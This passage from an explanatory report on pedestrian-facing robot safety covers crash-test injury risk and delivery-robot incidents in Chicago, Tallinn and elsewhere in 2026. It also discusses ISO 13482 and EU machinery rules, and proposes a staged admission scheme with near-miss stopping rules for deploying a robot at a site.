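Slowing the robot down does not solve the problem of falls, because the speed of the collision made little difference to how hard the dummy's head hit the ground. In 7 of the 14 child tests, and in one of the three in which the adult dummy fell, the head hit the concrete hard enough to make a serious injury more likely than not. Dummies can't step to catch themselves, so the tests don't show how often a bump would knock a person over. A frail patient in a hospital corridor is probably more likely to fall than a young person who sees the robot coming. A hospital therefore needs a lower collision rate than an office, even if the robot drives slowly in both.

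A site manager can combine the frequency and severity of collisions to estimate how often the robot would injure someone. If all six daily collisions were square hits on an adult's shin at 1.0 m/s, each with an estimated 7.7% chance of causing a fracture, there would be about one fracture every two days. This estimate is pessimistic because most real contacts are probably glancing. A builder can improve it by logging the relative speed, the angle and the part of the robot involved in every simulated collision, which takes almost no extra work.

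### What delivery robots did on pavements in 2026

The largest public record of robots among strangers comes from pavement delivery robots. The incidents below show which hazards the usual tests omit, but they can't be used to judge how well learned policies cope with people, because they involve whole commercial systems. The companies disclose little about how they train the robots, and remote staff can take over at least some of them.

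In March 2026, a robot from Serve Robotics drove straight into the side of a glass bus shelter in Chicago and shattered it. Two days later, a robot from Coco Robotics shattered another. The Spokesman-Review's *Food delivery robots shatter 2 Chicago bus shelters* reports that Serve was reviewing the incident to make improvements. Coco called its crash rare and isolated, and said it was the first collision with such a structure in over a million miles of deliveries.

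One event in a million miles is compatible with a long-run rate between one in 180,000 miles and one in 40 million. That figure also covers only one kind of accident. The two companies reported a handful of safety incidents over nearly 30,000 miles in Chicago in 2025. In one case, a man tripped over a Serve robot while trying to catch a bus and needed stitches. Serve replied that he had walked away without visible marks, but it later processed a claim for him.

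Neither reply explained why the robots failed to avoid the glass. Cameras and laser scanners have difficulty detecting transparent walls, and most of the simulators described earlier have either no walls or walls that the robot detects perfectly. Coco's robots can drive at about 5 mph, or 2.2 m/s. In a head-on collision with someone walking at 1.3 m/s, the combined speed would be 3.5 m/s, faster than in any of the crash tests.

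At about 6 p.m. on 26 October 2026, a delivery robot made by Starship Technologies entered a pedestrian crossing in Tallinn on a red light. A bus driver braked sharply, and several standing passengers fell. The bus hit the robot and pushed it along the road. The city's transport company said up to nine people were injured, according to ERR News' *Passengers injured after collision between bus and delivery robot in Tallinn*.

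None of the injured people touched the robot, so a test that counts contacts between robots and pedestrians would have recorded this crossing as harmless to people. But the harm limit in the definition of safe generalisation covers it, because the limit includes injuries that the robot's behaviour causes.

Starship's head of operations, Pepe Aaviksoo, said that darkness and a lit billboard behind the traffic lights may have made the robot misread the signal. The pedestrian and vehicle lights also lined up from where it stood, and its light sensor was not working properly. El Cronista's *Delivery robot ran a red light, crashed and fled the scene* reports that the absence of approaching vehicles may have influenced the robot's decision to cross. Apart from the faulty sensor, these conditions are ordinary on a city street, and the robot may have failed only because several of these causes occurred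 together.

The robots had passed this junction more than 4,000 times, Aaviksoo told the news agency dpa, whose report Rhein-Zeitung published as *Estland* (2026). If those passes were independent and free of errors, the error rate there was probably no higher than about one in 1,300. Starship's whole fleet makes more than 125,000 road crossings a day, according to Starship Technologies' *Autonomous Delivery Moves Into the Mainstream* (2026). At one error in 1,300 crossings, it would make over 90 errors a day.

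The bound also applies only to the mixture of conditions in those 4,000 passes. The clocks in Estonia had gone back the day before the crash, so the evening rush had just moved from dusk into darkness. The timing may be a coincidence, but it shows how conditions at a familiar junction can change enough overnight to make it effectively a new place for the robot.

The transport company said the robot had fled. Aaviksoo disputed this in ERR News' *Starship plans software changes to improve delivery robots' safety*, saying that the robot had contacted an office team, which moved it to the kerb, where it waited about ten minutes. Aaviksoo added that staff do not watch the robots constantly because Starship has several thousand of them. Starship also routed its robots away from the junction while it investigated, according to The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered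 a pedestrian crossing*, an entry in a register of robot incidents.

*Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that a 73-year-old woman in Arizona is suing Starship, alleging that a robot pushed her to the ground and rammed her repeatedly as she tried to get up. The allegation is unproven, but simulators are designed to end an episode at the first collision, so a policy trained in them gets no training in how to act next to someone lying on the ground.

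Many complaints are about people having to make way for the robots. A Chicago resident told MyJoyOnline that people often step into the street to get past them. A councillor in Glendale, California, saw a stand-off between a robot and an elderly person, and broken-down robots blocking the way. Starship replied that its robots are polite and that people need time to get used to them. Many pedestrians may get used to them, but that does not help someone in a wheelchair who can't step off the kerb.

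Robots can also obstruct one another. KIRO 7's *Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?* (2026) describes two that met outside a Miami restaurant and blocked each other until one backed out. CBS News' *Video of Coco delivery robot swarm in Lincoln Park goes viral* (2026) reports that residents of the Chicago neighborhood complained of pavement traffic jams after a video of a group of Coco robots spread online. The tests described earlier put a single robot among people, so they would miss both problems.

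This record is not enough to rank the companies or calculate a reliable injury rate. An Estonian road safety official told ERR News that the national register contained no accidents in which a delivery robot had hurt someone, but that some may have gone unreported. News reports cover incidents such as shattered glass and injured bus passengers, but usually not a pedestrian who stumbles and walks on.

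### What the rules ask for

The main international safety standard for robots of this kind is ISO 13482. The edition in force for most of the past decade dates from 2014, and ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* lists its replacement as a final draft awaiting approval. *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*, a page by the testing company Intertek, already refers to a 2026 European edition. A contract that requires compliance should therefore name the edition.

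The contents of the 2024 draft, listed in iTeh Standards' *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, match many of the premises behind a safety filter. The draft has clauses on collisions, braking, speed control, object detection, navigation and autonomous decisions, and an annex gives an example of how to evaluate braking distance. The performance it requires of a safety function depends on how severe an injury could be, how probable the hazard is and whether the person could avoid it. This is the same reasoning as in the shin example, and it gives a builder a use for the crash-test results.

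The draft standard sets no requirements for robots taking part in road traffic, according to the scope statement in iTeh Standards' *Robotics*. A robot could therefore meet the standard and still misread a traffic light, as the robot in Tallinn did. If a route crosses a road, the operator needs separate evidence that the robot can cross it safely.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, according to a note by the Northern Ireland Assembly. It requires an independent body to assess products whose safety functions rely on machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", so manufacturers can't certify these products themselves.

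It is less clear whether this covers a policy whose weights no longer change once the robot is on sale. A frozen network does not evolve in the everyday sense, but Cristal Standards (2025), an industry commentary, reads the phrase as describing what the system can do, so that it covers behaviour learned during training as well as learning that continues in use. This interpretation is not settled law, but a builder who plans for it will be prepared if the authorities agree.

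The wording gives builders another reason to keep the policy and the safety filter separate. A programmed filter that checks stopping distances does not learn, so the special rules probably would not apply to it. On the broad reading, they probably would apply to a barrier function that a network has learned, such as Derajić's. If a robot has no filter and relies on its policy to avoid people, it is hard to argue that the policy has no safety function.

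An amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026 moved machinery to a list of products to which only a few articles of the EU's AI Act apply directly. Without this change, the Act would have added further duties. Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the text. The European Commission must now write the relevant requirements into the Machinery Regulation, with effect from 2 August 2028, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*.

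Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* objects that this leaves about two years without binding rules on matters such as the quality of training data for safety components in machines. This gap affects crowd robots because the simulated people they train with are part of their training data. The independent assessment under the Machinery Regulation should cover part of the gap if the assessor asks which simulated people the robot trained with.

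Each city decides whether robots may use its pavements. Toronto has prohibited them since 2021, San Francisco limits them to less busy areas, and Chicago has banned them from two small areas, MyJoyOnline reports. Elsewhere in Chicago, they operate under a pilot programme that two city departments run to assess "benefits and risks". The pilot expires in May 2027 unless the council extends it or ends it sooner, according to CBS News' *Chicago lawsuits accuse robot delivery companies Coco and Serve*. The companies must pay for damage such as the broken shelters.

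A pilot with an end date is a sensible form of permit because the operator has to make its case again, but it works only if the city has decided what it wants to learn. The Glendale councillor's list of wanted rules includes insurance, accessibility standards and limits in areas with many pedestrians, but no measured rate of collisions or near misses. Serve expanded to Chicago's South Side while the pilot there was still running. CBS News' *Serve Robotics expands food delivery robot service to Chicago's South Side* reports that a company director, when asked whether a crash like the one in March could happen again, said Serve had taken "the appropriate steps" with the city and communities. A city could reasonably ask for more, such as the results of driving the corrected robot towards glass shelters at different times of day.

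### Letting the robot in by stages

A site manager can admit the robot under narrow conditions and relax them as it meets criteria that everyone agreed on before the first crossing. The numbers below suit a robot that makes about 200 crossings a day and would need adjusting for another site.

| Stage | Conditions | Who can stop the robot | Requirement for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | Whole site, all hours | A person drives it | Its sensors find people reliably in every listed condition |
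| Accompanied | Quiet hours, low speed | Someone walking beside it | 3,000 crossings without a contact or a rescue |
| Extended | Busier conditions, added one at a time | Staff nearby | Near misses stay within the limit in each condition |
| Routine | Listed conditions only | Staff on call | None, but the stopping rules stay in force |

The list of permitted conditions should be specific enough that staff can tell at a glance whether the robot may drive. It covers the routes, hours, maximum number of people nearby, lighting, floor and the robot's top speed. It should also include what the robot does when a condition no longer holds, such as waiting in a marked bay when a corridor fills up.

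The team gathers the facts for the list during the recording stage. A person steers the robot around the site while its sensors and software run, and the team measures how fast people walk, where they appear from behind corners and which walls are glass. The team can also compare the commands the policy proposes with what the driver did, without putting anyone at risk. This comparison can't show how people would have reacted if the robot had followed those commands, so the accompanied stage is still needed.

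If the team lowers the top speed for the early stages, it should use a policy trained at that speed, so that the robot does not move aside too late.

**Supervision.** The person beside the robot needs a stop button and enough distance to use it. A remote operator is a poor substitute at this stage. If the operator takes 1.5 seconds to notice a problem and react, a robot moving at 1 m/s and a person walking towards it at 1.3 m/s will have moved almost 3.5 m closer together. Remote staff can free a stuck robot or move it off a road, as happened in Tallinn, but they can seldom prevent a collision.

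Testers should log each stop by the supervisor as a failure unless a replay shows that the robot would have stopped by itself. Otherwise, a robot could appear safe only because its supervisor was careful. The supervisor should also be inconspicuous if possible, because people may behave differently around a robot with an attendant. Some of the crossings should involve visitors, because staff may have learned to keep out of the robot's way.

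If the robot completes 3,000 accompanied crossings without a contact or a rescue, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.1%. These crossings take 15 days, and a rate at that bound could still mean one failure every five days, so the next stage adds busy conditions one at a time and keeps staff nearby.

Collisions should be too rare by now to guide decisions, so the team has to count near misses and other milder events. It might log every approach within 0.3 m of a person, every hard stop, every command the safety filter replaced and every time the robot lost track of someone nearby. Sensors will miss the person who jumps aside or steps into the road, so someone has to watch a random sample of the video, and the robot should display a phone number that passers-by can call to report such incidents.

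The ratio of near misses to collisions differs between sites, so a low count of near misses does not prove that collisions are rare. A rising count is still a useful warning, and it appears well before the first injury.

**Stopping rules.** Some events should stop the robot at once regardless of the statistics, including any injury, any contact with a person while the robot is moving, and any crossing of a boundary or a red light. The robot stays out of service until the team has found the cause and tested the correction. If the problem affects only one place or one hour, the manager can close just that place or hour to the robot, as Starship did with its junction.

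The site needs a numerical rule for when near misses should pause the robot. Suppose it accepts near misses in 1% of crossings, or about ten in the 1,000 crossings the robot makes in five days, and pauses the robot if it reaches 17 in that period. A robot exactly at the accepted rate then has about a 3% chance of being paused unnecessarily. A robot with twice that rate has a 78% chance of being paused in the first five days, and one with three times the rate is almost certain to be. Over 20 such periods, the robot at the accepted rate has a 42% chance of at least one unnecessary pause. That is acceptable in a hospital, and the team can lower the chance by raising the threshold, as long as it does so before seeing the results.

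The rules need to be in writing because the pressure to relax them comes later, when the operator has customers and the robot has gone weeks without trouble. They should name the person who can take the robot out of service, and that person should not work for the operator.

If the robot or the site changes, the robot returns to an earlier stage. After retraining, earlier crossings no longer count towards the policy's record. When the robot gets a new sensor or a heavier load, or when building work starts in the corridor or autumn evenings first turn dark, the team should recheck the list of permitted conditions and accompany the robot until it has made enough crossings under the new conditions.
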